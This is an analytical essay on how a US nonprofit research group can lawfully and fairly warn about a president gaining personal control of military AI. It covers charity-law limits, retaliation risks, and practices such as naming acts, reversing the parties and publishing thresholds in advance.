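Suppose the research group with two drafts is a 501(c)(3) organization and is considering these sentences.

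| Sentence | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "The president's new order lets agencies search citizens' messages with AI and no warrant, and Congress should overturn it." | Allowed |
| "This president cannot be trusted with military AI." | Doubtful |
| "Vote against the president's party in November, before he uses AI to make himself impossible to remove." | Forbidden |

The sentence about the order criticizes an act and responds to an event outside the campaign. In *Praising and Criticizing Incumbents*, the Alliance for Justice, a progressive group that advises nonprofits on these rules, gives such criticism a "green light" if it also comes well before an election and the charity has a record of similar criticism. One of its examples is a charity director's response to an order by Donald Trump banning certain types of visas.

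The sentence about trust judges the president personally. After the 2020 election, the Alliance for Justice advised charities in *What Can a Nonprofit Say About a Potential 2024 Trump Candidacy?* that they could call the Trump administration's policies cruel but should not discuss Trump's fitness as a candidate for 2024. If the president isn't running for anything, the sentence is harsh criticism of an official, and the ban probably doesn't apply. If he is running and the group publishes it in October, the IRS could easily read it as opposition to a candidate.

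The last sentence tells people how to vote. The president is not on the midterm ballot, but his party's candidates are, and the IRS counts a party label as one way of identifying a candidate. A vaguer appeal can pass. Kindell and Reilly's *Election Year Issues*, an IRS training text with no legal authority, describes a group that sent out a message headed "I'm Fed Up With Congress" a few days before congressional elections and encouraged people to vote. The IRS found too little evidence of a violation because the message did not single out any candidate or party.

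The draft that names the leader also identifies the acts that worry the group's staff, so it is much closer to the sentence about the order than to the appeal for votes. Charity law gives the group a reason to publish in March instead of October and to keep voting out of the text, but it does not force the group to publish the draft that leaves out the name.

### Can a president who cannot run again be a candidate?

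The 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump has already been elected twice, but he may still count as a candidate for tax purposes. Tax law defines a candidate as anyone who "offers himself, or is proposed by others" as a contestant for elective office. Kindell and Reilly give the example of Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, who said he was not running for president in 1992 but became a candidate under this definition when supporters urged New Hampshire voters to write in his name. They also point out that broadcasting regulators count only people who are legally qualified for the office, a condition the tax definition doesn't include.

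Other people have proposed a third term for Trump. In February 2025, fundraising messages benefiting a Texas congressman asked voters if they were "ready to give President Trump a THIRD TERM", and Trump's political operation objected, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Rep. August Pfluger benefits from fund drive promoting third Trump term* (2025). The watchdog group CREW notes that former Trump adviser Steve Bannon has claimed there is a plan for a third term, and that Representative Andy Ogles introduced an amendment to allow one. Roll Call's opinion column *Trump is running for reelection (right now)* (2025) argued that Trump was already raising money and selling merchandise like a candidate.

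Trump himself has become less encouraging about a third term. In August 2026 he told CBS News, "I'd love to run, but the law is very strong," according to Washington Examiner's *Trump addresses 2028 presidential run* (2026). Later that month, Associated Press' *Trump still suggests he may seek a 3rd term* (2026) described him talking in speeches about life after January 2029.

Kindell and Reilly add that a prominent politician doesn't become a candidate just because people speculate about a run. On this evidence, Trump probably isn't one as of December 2026, though a cautious lawyer could not rule it out. A charity can reduce the remaining risk by writing, for example, "The Constitution does not allow a third term," which states the law, rather than "He does not deserve a third term," which treats him as a candidate. The larger risk will soon involve other politicians. If Vice President JD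 Vance runs in 2028, criticism of "the administration" will also be criticism of a candidate.

### How strictly does the IRS enforce the ban?

The IRS has rarely pursued charities for campaigning. It investigated 205 from fiscal year 2010 through 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). That is about 26 a year, out of well over a million charities.

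The rules may also be loosening for churches. In 2025 the government joined two churches in asking a Texas court to stop the IRS from enforcing the ban against them. The court dismissed the case in March 2026, and the churches appealed. The Treasury then announced plans for guidance on what religious organizations may say. None of this would help a secular research group. Lawyers writing in Law360's *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* (2025) called the rules "both unpredictable and demanding" and advised all nonprofits to focus on reducing their risk.

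Many charities want to keep the ban. In July 2025, more than 1,000 organizations signed a letter to Trump defending it, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Press Trump to Keep Politics Out of Church* (2025) reported. They warned that endorsements by religious leaders could damage many nonprofits' reputation for independence. *Nature* lost trust after endorsing Joe Biden, which suggests that their concern is reasonable.

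Some conservatives think charities on the left already break the rules. The Washington Examiner's *How 'nonpartisan' voter registration groups generate votes for Democrats* argues that supposedly neutral registration drives work for one party. In March 2026, Representative Claudia Tenney asked the IRS to investigate reports that at least 650 nonprofits had made political contributions totaling over $400,000 (*Congresswoman Tenney Refers Potential 501(c)(3) Violations to IRS for Investigation*). A charity that contributes to a candidate of any party clearly breaks the rules, so investigating such reports need not be harassment.

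### The dispute over EA Global

An institution can also cite charity law when it has another reason for staying quiet. One critic accused the Centre for Effective Altruism of doing this at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists that it held in San Francisco in February 2026. In an online discussion afterward, the critic wrote that the Centre had not allowed any talks or events on democracy there and had given its 501(c)(3) status as the reason. The critic thought the Centre was really afraid of angering the Trump administration. The critic and some colleagues had organized an unofficial event on democracy alongside the conference and reported that it was well attended.

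The ban on democracy sessions is alleged, and the critic is guessing at the motive. Someone at the Centre who was not directly involved in setting the policy reportedly thought it came from scrambling rather than strategy, which is a less flattering but more innocent explanation.

The Centre's own published rule is narrower. On June 19 it added a line to its code of conduct explaining that charities host the conferences, including an American 501(c)(3) and a British charity, so the events cannot legally include partisan content, such as fundraising or advocacy for parties or candidates. That is a fair description of the law. The rule would not prohibit a talk on V-Dem's ratings of Congress or on who should control military AI. The Centre added the line four months after the San Francisco conference, so the line is not evidence of what the organizers told people in February.

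A conference organizer could have honest reasons to avoid the subject. It can't control everything speakers say, and a session about a sitting president in an election year could turn into an appeal for votes. But if the Centre did tell people that the law prohibited any session on democracy, it misinformed them and may have made other charities more cautious than they need to be.

One critic said they would respect the Centre more if it admitted being afraid. That would be more candid, but saying it is silent because it fears the government would itself criticize the government, which the silence was meant to avoid. The same critic made a more practical suggestion, that the Centre remain cautious while other organizations take more political risks.

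### How real is the danger of retaliation?

The administration has given institutions good reason to be afraid. In early 2025 Trump issued executive orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Nine firms, most of which had not received an order, made deals with the administration and promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work. Four others sued, and by the end of June each had won in a federal district court. The administration appealed.

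Universities faced the same choice. In April 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard, which had rejected demands about its hiring, admissions and programs. Officials said they were acting against antisemitism on campus. Columbia settled in July for about $220 million. In September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze on Harvard's funding was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the university for exercising its right to free speech. The administration appealed that ruling too. In 2026 a judge made a similar finding of retaliation in Anthropic's case.

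Most of these institutions had refused a demand, or had worked for or employed the president's opponents. Two nonprofits are more like the research group, because they mainly investigate and publish. In April 2025, Trump publicly questioned the charitable status of CREW, which had often accused him of breaking ethics rules. That August, a federal judge blocked the Federal Trade Commission's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

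There is no well-known case of the administration punishing an institution just for publishing a research paper that named Trump as a threat to democracy. That may be because the administration ignores such papers, or because institutions with much to lose avoid publishing them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the administration has aimed a large share of its allegations at universities, international relief groups and racial-equity organizations. A small institute that studies AI is therefore not a typical target.

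A small group would be much easier to ruin than Harvard, which can afford years of litigation. Suppose a group with $300,000 in savings sees a 1% chance of an investigation that would cost $500,000 in legal fees. The expected cost is only $5,000, but if the investigation came, the group would run out of money before it could win.

### The September 2025 memorandum

On September 25, 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed the memorandum "Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence", usually known as NSPM-7. It directs federal agencies to investigate organized political violence and its funders, and directs the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt group finances such violence. It also lists anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity as common motives of such violence.

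Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union called the NSPM-7 memorandum "chilling to read" in *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025). Jindia and Benavidez (2026) call it a blueprint for suppressing dissent in *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, but accept that it gives the government no new powers. Lawyers advising charities in Georgia noted in April 2026 that such directives do not themselves revoke anyone's 501(c)(3) status (Smelcer and Kamins, *Recent Executive Actions on Public Sector Loan Forgiveness and "Political Violence"*).

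NSPM-7 was still in use in the fall of 2026. In July, Haas (2026) described it in *Trump Admin's Campaign Against 'Radical Left Terrorism'* as the legal basis for a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. By October, according to Jindia and Benavidez, the White House and the Justice Department had issued further directives expanding on it, and Trump's allies in Congress were investigating left-leaning and moderate organizations. Opposition extends beyond the left. Talking Points Memo covered a joint protest in *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump's NSPM-7* (2026).

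Some of the crimes are real. In one of the main cases, someone shot a police officer outside an immigration detention center in Texas in July 2025, which any government would investigate. The danger is that officials will treat opinions they dislike as evidence that a nonprofit is linked to such crimes.

The IRS's old enforcement record may therefore be a poor guide to the future. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that officials planned to put Trump allies in the agency's criminal division to make it easier to pursue left-leaning groups. The Treasury has also proposed new reporting rules for nonprofits. The administration says the rules will increase transparency, while left-leaning groups fear officials will use them to choose targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026).

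Conservative groups have had similar fears. In 2013, under President Barack Obama, the IRS admitted that it had given extra scrutiny to applications from groups with names like "Tea Party", though a later review found that it had also singled out some groups with left-leaning names. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York official for allegedly pressing insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. The actions of 2025 and 2026 have affected more kinds of institutions and come more directly from the president, but a rule against political retaliation would protect both sides.

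### The Kalven Report and its exception

Many universities had a principle of official silence long before Trump took office. In 1967, during student protests against the Vietnam War, a University of Chicago committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. argued that a university should almost never take an official position on political questions. The committee wrote that the university is "the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the critic", and argued that it cannot adopt a collective view without putting pressure on members who disagree. Under this principle, individual professors remain free to name anyone they like.

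The Kalven committee made an exception for threats to a university's own mission and to free inquiry, which it thought obliged the university to defend itself as an institution. Harvard's lawsuit fits this exception well, as does a statement against "unprecedented government overreach and political interference" that hundreds of college leaders signed in April 2025. The statement did not name Trump, although the exception would have allowed it to.

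The exception does not easily cover general warnings about democracy. A university could officially object to a president who cut grants because of what its professors taught. It would be harder to justify an official warning that the same president might use military AI to cancel an election. Requiring a direct threat to teaching or research keeps the exception usable, because nearly every dispute about elections affects democracy somehow. Universities can lose their freedom under authoritarian rulers, as Central European University found when Viktor Orbán's government forced most of its teaching out of Hungary, but a university that took this as a reason to speak on every threat to democracy would soon have official views on gerrymandering and campaign finance.

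The Kalven Report's reasoning applies less well to a small institute that studies how leaders concentrate power, because its staff have come together to answer one question, whereas a university houses thousands of people with conflicting views. If the institute's answer includes a leader's name, publishing that name is part of its work.

### Germany restrains its officeholders

US charity law restricts what nonprofits say about candidates, while a president can freely attack the other party. In Germany, officeholders also have a duty of neutrality, which the Federal Constitutional Court derives from political parties' constitutional right to equal opportunity. Ministers may, as politicians, criticize a party, but they may not use the resources or authority of their office for this.

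In 2015 the education minister, Johanna Wanka, used her ministry's website to call for a "red card" for the AfD, a far-right party. The court ruled in 2018 that she had violated the party's rights. In 2022 it ruled 5–3 against Angela Merkel, who as chancellor had used an official trip abroad to call the election of a state premier with AfD votes "unforgivable". In both cases the court judged how they had used their offices and did not decide whether they were right about the AfD.

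In 2025 the argument spread to private groups that receive public money. That January the center-right CDU/CSU passed a motion on migration with the AfD's votes, and large crowds protested. The day after the February election, the CDU/CSU group in parliament sent the government 551 questions about the neutrality of publicly funded organizations, including the protest group Omas gegen Rechts ("Grannies against the Right") and the investigative newsroom Correctiv. The outgoing government replied in March that it saw no evidence for the claim that such groups formed a "shadow structure".

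The CDU/CSU's concern was reasonable, because a minister who may not spend public money on a campaign against a party should not be able to pay a charity to run one. But a group doesn't become part of the state by accepting a grant for youth work, and it keeps its right to protest. The fairest test is probably what the grant pays for. A group should not spend a grant for civics lessons on placards against the CDU, but it could buy them with its members' donations, subject to the tax rules for charities.

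Tax rules for charities can be stricter outside the United States. In 2019 Germany's highest tax court ruled against the charitable status of Attac, a network critical of globalization, because general political campaigning, even without endorsing a candidate, was not a charitable purpose.

Germany also has an official procedure for deciding whether a party threatens democracy. The Constitutional Court can ban a party that seeks to abolish the democratic order, after hearing evidence and the party's defense. It banned two in the 1950s. In 2017 it found that the neo-Nazi NPD had such aims but was too weak to achieve them, and left it legal. A cautious German charity can wait for a ruling like that and cite it, although the wait may last years. American courts can rule on particular acts, but none can declare a party or a president a threat to democracy. An American institution that wants to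 make that charge must therefore do so on its own authority.

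## Which ways of speaking are both fair and accurate?

An institution with no court ruling to cite must show readers how it reached its own judgment. Election observers, humanitarian organizations and American democracy groups have dealt with this problem for decades. Five of their practices could help a research group that wants to warn about a leader, though each can go wrong.

### One warning in four versions

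On March 3, a fictional president named Marsh cancels a rule requiring two officials to approve any use of armed AI drones inside the country. On April 20, Marsh orders the drones' software to accept commands directly from the president's office. The previous president, Ellery, who belonged to the other party, bought the drones but kept the two-person rule. Nobody outside the White House knows why Marsh made the changes.

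The research group could publish any of these warnings:

- Actor-neutral: "A head of state with personal control of military AI could use it to stay in power unlawfully."
- Falsely balanced: "Presidents of both parties have expanded the military's use of AI, and each party says the other can't be trusted with it."
- Act-based, with a name: "On March 3 President Marsh ended the rule that two officials must approve any use of armed drones in this country. On April 20 Marsh ordered the drones to take commands directly from the president's office. One person can now send them against people here. President Ellery kept the rule, and Congress should restore it for every president."
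- Partisan: "Marsh's party is building a robot army to make its leader a dictator. Vote it out in November."

| Version | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-neutral | Any leader with this power could misuse it | A plausible account of how | That Marsh has just removed a safeguard |
| Falsely balanced | Both parties have used military AI and distrust each other | Purchase records and quotations | That only one president removed the safeguard |
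| Act-based, with a name | Marsh issued two orders that together give one person control | Both orders, Ellery's rule, and knowledge of how the drones work | Marsh's motive and the chance of misuse |
| Partisan | Marsh's whole party wants a dictatorship | Proof of intent, and of the party's part in it | That nobody knows the motive |

The falsely balanced version misleads even though everything in it is true. The actor-neutral version would have been the most accurate of the four on March 2, because nobody had yet removed a safeguard, but by April 21 it omits the most important news.

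Marsh's supporters can check the act-based version against the two orders and point out any mistake, though some readers will find it timid because it includes no accusation that Marsh is planning anything. Its weakest sentence is the one about what one person can now do. That sentence is wrong if an Air Force technician still has to load every mission, so the group should find out whether that's the case before publishing.

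### Name acts and dates

Protect Democracy's *The Authoritarian Playbook* (2022), a guide for journalists, describes seven tactics of aspiring authoritarians and gives American examples of each. On the press, the group went beyond calling Donald Trump hostile and listed ways he had used or threatened to use government power against journalists. These included a review of postal rates meant to punish the owner of the Washington Post and threats to revoke broadcast licenses.

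Protect Democracy began the guide's discussion of executive power with Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court from nine members to 15 and the Reagan administration's evasion of congressional limits on support for Nicaraguan rebels. It then argued that Trump had taken such abuses "to new heights". Readers who reject that comparison can still see what Protect Democracy was comparing him with.

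Documenting that something happened doesn't prove that it belongs on a list of authoritarian tactics. Under "scapegoating vulnerable communities", the guide includes the Trump administration's rollback of a fair housing rule and more than 40 Texas bills on transgender people. Many conservatives supported those measures for reasons unrelated to keeping anyone in office. A conservative who was troubled by the broadcast threats may conclude from these entries that the whole list is just things progressives dislike. Protect Democracy itself conceded that no "mechanical test" separates authoritarian moves from hard-nosed politics.

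Writers can also name an act and leave out who did it. After the 2022 midterms, international observers criticized efforts to undermine trust in the election "by baselessly questioning its integrity", but the opening summary of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *United States midterm elections competitive, but polarized* (2022) did not identify the people responsible. Observers may have good diplomatic reasons for this, but an American voter could not learn from the summary which candidates to hold responsible.

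Judging acts one at a time can also hide a pattern. Suppose Marsh issues five worrying orders, and each has a 60% chance of an innocent explanation. If the explanations are unrelated, the chance that all five are innocent is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But if one innocent motive, such as preparing for a war, would explain all five, the chance could be close to 60%. A writer who lists the orders together should discuss the best single innocent explanation for all of them, or the length of the list will make the case seem stronger than it is.

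### Reverse the parties

Before publishing, the research group can ask whether it would object if Ellery had issued the same two orders. Nearly everyone will answer yes. The group can also ask whether it did object when Ellery's party did something similar, which is harder to fake an answer to.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has brought similar cases against administrations of both parties. It sued over warrantless wiretapping under George W. Bush in 2006 and over the mass collection of phone records under Barack Obama in 2013. These cases are better evidence of fairness than the ACLU's statement, early in Trump's first term, that it had challenged the administration of every president since Woodrow Wilson. That statement proves little on its own, because a group could say the same after bringing one minor lawsuit against each Democrat and 50 against each Republican.

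In one statement, the ACLU said it was organizing resistance to "unconstitutional policies", whichever party held power, and teaching some 200,000 people how to "fight the Trump agenda". The first phrase easily passes the reversal test, but the second fails because a president's agenda also includes lawful plans that voters chose, and "fight the Obama agenda" would have sounded like a Republican slogan.

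The test can't settle everything. If no president from the other party has done anything comparable, the group has no record to show. People can also disagree about which cases are alike, such as whether breaking a norm first is comparable to breaking it in retaliation.

A group can reduce its bias by preparing two copies of a draft that differ only in the president's name and party. Half of the reviewers read about President Marsh, and the other half read about President Ellery. If the first half find the orders alarming and the second half find the same orders merely unwise, the draft's argument depends on the reviewers' opinion of Marsh.

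A group that worries too much about its record may start seeking an equal result. In its early years, during the Cold War, Amnesty International had each local group work for three prisoners: one from a Western country, one from a communist country and one from the developing world. This rule was a sensible way to protect Amnesty's reputation, and it didn't mislead anyone who knew about it. But the cases chosen this way couldn't show which governments held the most political prisoners.

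### Publish the threshold in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and helps civilians in wars, so it depends on the consent of governments and armed groups that may be committing crimes. It prefers to raise violations with them in private. Since 1981 it has published guidelines on when it will go further, partly to make its behavior predictable.

The revised version, the ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), sets four conditions for a public condemnation. The violations must be major and either repeated or likely to be repeated. ICRC staff must have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources must have established that they occurred. Private appeals must have failed, and publicity must be in the interest of the people affected.

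None of these conditions depends on who the offender is. If the ICRC condemned one army based on rumors but demanded eyewitnesses before condemning another, outsiders could point to the rule it had broken.

Committing to criteria beforehand also seems to make people judge more fairly. The psychologist Charles Ebersole had people evaluate studies comparing day care with care at home. Participants who had not committed to criteria found fault with the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs, but this bias disappeared among those who had committed first.

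The ICRC's thresholds do much less to prevent delay. The ICRC "reserves the right" to condemn when all four conditions hold, but does not promise to, and can nearly always decide that one more private meeting might work. USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *name and shame campaign* (2015) quotes researchers who found that the ICRC tended to speak out only after a massacre. During the war in Bosnia it voiced its concerns 13 times, 11 of them quite mildly. The researchers also found that its condemnations did not reduce the killing in the following weeks, so speaking sooner might not have saved anyone. However, a group whose purpose is to warn people has to speak before the event happens.

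The Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors' *Declaration of Global Principles for Non-Partisan Election Observation and Monitoring* (2012) makes regular public reports a responsibility of election observers. More than 160 organizations in over 75 countries have endorsed it. Regular reporting is a partial remedy because an observer who has to report on a fixed date can't put off a judgment until it is convenient.

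The research group could combine the two approaches. Before an election, when nobody knows who will win, it would announce that it will name any president who removes the two-person rule without replacing it within 60 days, and that it will publish within 30 days after that. Marsh's order of March 3 starts the 60-day period, so Marsh has until May 2 to provide a substitute. If there is none, the group must publish by June 1. These deadlines prevent staff who dislike Marsh from rushing out an accusation in March, or a director with a meeting at the Pentagon in June from delaying it until July.

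A president could still avoid the threshold, for instance by keeping the rule but making a relative the second official. The group should therefore allow itself to speak about acts it did not foresee when it set the threshold, as long as it says that it is making an exception and explains why. It should do this rarely, because frequent exceptions would make the threshold meaningless.

### Divide the work openly

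An organization that needs access can leave public accusations to others. The ICRC keeps its reports on prison visits confidential and does not testify about specific violations in legal proceedings. Human rights groups that don't need to enter those prisons can publish what former prisoners tell them.

Groups working on AI and power could divide their work in a similar way. Forethought has usually described the danger without naming Trump. It proposes an organization that would track executive orders, agency directives, emergency declarations and government purchases of AI, request official records, and publish the most important developments. Such an organization might have found and publicized Marsh's two orders. Another group could then advise the officials who might restore the two-person rule, without giving an opinion of Marsh.

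Suppose the advisory group's staff privately agree that Marsh is dangerous. Their silence is honest if the group has a published policy of not judging individual leaders, because then nobody can reasonably mistake the silence for approval. The ICRC worries about this mistake even though its policy is well known. When private talks are going badly, it may say so publicly without revealing what was said, partly so that people don't take its silence as "tacit approval".

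If an official asks the advisory group whether Marsh is a threat, it can honestly reply that it doesn't comment on individuals, but not that it has no view. It would also be dishonest to tell the official that the more outspoken groups are exaggerating, or to blame charity law for a silence that the law doesn't require. If the two groups planned their roles together or share a funder, they should disclose that, or readers will think they reached their positions independently.

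Election observers have a stricter rule for cases where their presence alone could mislead. The Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors expects them to make every effort not to lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic election. If necessary, they should end their mission and publicly explain why. An advisory group could apply the same rule by deciding in advance what would make it resign from a government panel. Without such a rule, it may end up helping to write guidance for using Marsh's drones.

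The main weakness of this arrangement is that nearly every group would rather have the quiet role, which brings meetings and influence with little risk. Each group can assume that another will speak out, but if they all assume this, nobody will. Funders could help by paying for the riskier public work, including its legal costs.

Discretion doesn't guarantee access, either. ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, normally sends a team to assess a country's needs months before a vote. Before the November 2026 midterms, The Fulcrum's *The New Fight Over Election Observation* reported that ODIHR's public calendar listed no such visit to the United States, but cautioned that this did not prove the U.S. government had failed to invite the observers.

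### State the rule, then say who is closest to breaking it

On August 8, 2025, the League of Women Voters of California responded to a Democratic plan to redraw the state's congressional districts. In its *LWV California Statement on Proposed Mid-Cycle Redistricting* (2025), the League joined its sister League in Texas in opposing every attempt to gerrymander districts for a party. It also said it was "squarely in the fight" against Trump's "authoritarian and dangerous policies". The League thus named the president it considered a threat while opposing a plan that would have helped his opponents.

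The research group could write: "No president should be able to command armed AI systems alone. As of June 1, President Marsh is the closest to having that power, because of the orders of March 3 and April 20." When Marsh leaves office, the group can change the name without rewriting the rule. A Marsh supporter can also accept the rule while disputing that Marsh is the closest to having that power.

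But someone can be the closest without being close. If every president had kept the two-person rule and one had complained about it, that president would be the "closest" to breaking it, and saying so would make the complaint sound far more serious than it was. The group has to say how close the president is and what would change its answer. It also has to look at the alternatives, including company executives, before it can say "closest".

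Journalists will often quote the name and leave out the rule. The group can make this harder by putting both in one sentence, though headline writers will probably still leave out the rule.

Organizations also differ in what they presume at the start. Protect Democracy's *About Us* describes a "nonpartisan, anti-authoritarianism group" dedicated to defeating the authoritarian threat, with a staff that includes conservatives, moderates and progressives. Election observers promise not to prejudge whether an election is credible. Either approach can be nonpartisan, but Protect Democracy is an advocate that has already concluded there is a threat, and readers should expect it to argue for that conclusion. A research group that wants to be trusted as an observer should investigate before it describes itself as a defender against anybody.

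### Can people choose the standard to fit the verdict?

All five practices rely on a standard, and a skeptic can object that people choose standards to get the verdicts they want. Common Cause, a nonpartisan group that has long fought gerrymandering, shows why this objection is hard to dismiss.

On July 24, 2025, Common Cause called the redistricting plans of Texas Republicans and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, "wrong" and "anti-democratic", according to the Washington Examiner's *California Common Cause board members resign in wake of redistricting battle* (2025). On August 12, Common Cause announced that it would not condemn plans that met six new "fairness criteria". Newsom confirmed California's plan the same day (Michigan Public, 2025).

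Common Cause's *Policy Statement on Mid-Decade Redistricting Response* sets six criteria. A new map must be a proportional response to gerrymanders in other states, involve real public participation, avoid racial discrimination, and expire after the 2030 census. The state's leaders must also endorse independent redistricting and two federal voting bills. Common Cause found that California met all six criteria and Texas met none. It said it would neither support nor oppose California's plan. The Examiner overstated this position by describing it as support, though losing a likely opponent certainly helped Newsom. Several members of Common Cause's California advisory board resigned.

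Some of the criteria had predictable results regardless of the maps. Texas redrew its districts first, so its plan could not be a response to another state's. Almost no Republican in Congress supported the two federal bills, so few Republican governors would have endorsed them, whatever their state's map looked like. The lack of an expiry date in Texas's plan matters little, because every state has to redraw its districts after the 2030 census anyway.

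The racial effects of the Texas map were disputed in court. That leaves public participation as the clear difference, since Californians voted on their map and Texans did not. This is a real reason to treat the two plans differently, but a much narrower one than a score of six to zero suggests.

Common Cause openly described its new policy as "a last resort" after the Supreme Court had refused to limit partisan gerrymandering and Congress had failed to ban it. It argued that condemning every plan equally would amount to asking one side to disarm. That is a serious argument about self-defense that people who hate gerrymandering can accept. But it is a judgment about how to respond when the other side breaks a norm, and calling it a set of fairness criteria made it look more like a measurement.

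The criteria were at least on record by 2026, when Virginia's Democrats proposed a map that would add several solidly Democratic seats. Common Cause (2026) found that this plan met them too. It gave Virginia credit for federal reform because Governor Abigail Spanberger had cosponsored the two bills while in Congress, and for racial equity because civil rights groups had raised no objections. This applied the criteria leniently. There would be better evidence that Common Cause holds both parties to one standard if it had found that a Democratic plan failed.

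People can choose a standard that suits the conclusion they already favor without noticing, evidently even when they feel they are being fair. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants assessing candidates for police chief tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the male candidate had. When researchers repeated the experiment with a larger sample, they found the opposite bias, and participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that favored women.

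The choice of criteria can determine which party looks worse. If there are ten reasonable tests of a party's respect for democracy, and Party A does worse on six and Party B on four, a scholar who uses only five tests has 252 possible lists to choose from. Party A does worse on most of the tests in 186 of them, and Party B in the other 66. A scholar on either side can therefore choose a convenient list and apply it honestly.

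The remedy is to report all ten tests, or to say how often the verdict changes with the list. A verdict that holds on 186 of 252 lists deserves more confidence than one that holds on 20. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody also chose the ten tests, and trying to cancel an election surely matters more than skipping a press conference. But a critic now has to propose a missing test or a different weight, and others can check whether it changes the result.

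It is safer to judge a political actor by existing standards than by new ones. Election observers, for example, judge a government by its own laws and the international commitments that apply to it, and they promise to disclose their benchmarks. A president accused of breaking those rules can't easily complain that observers invented them to target him.

Groups that study military AI have fewer existing rules to borrow. According to Forethought, no rules deal specifically with the US military's use of general-purpose AI systems, so the research group may have to write its own. It could ask some of Marsh's supporters and some of Ellery's to help draft the two-person rule before the next election. If both sides sign it, neither can easily say later that the group designed the rule to condemn its president.
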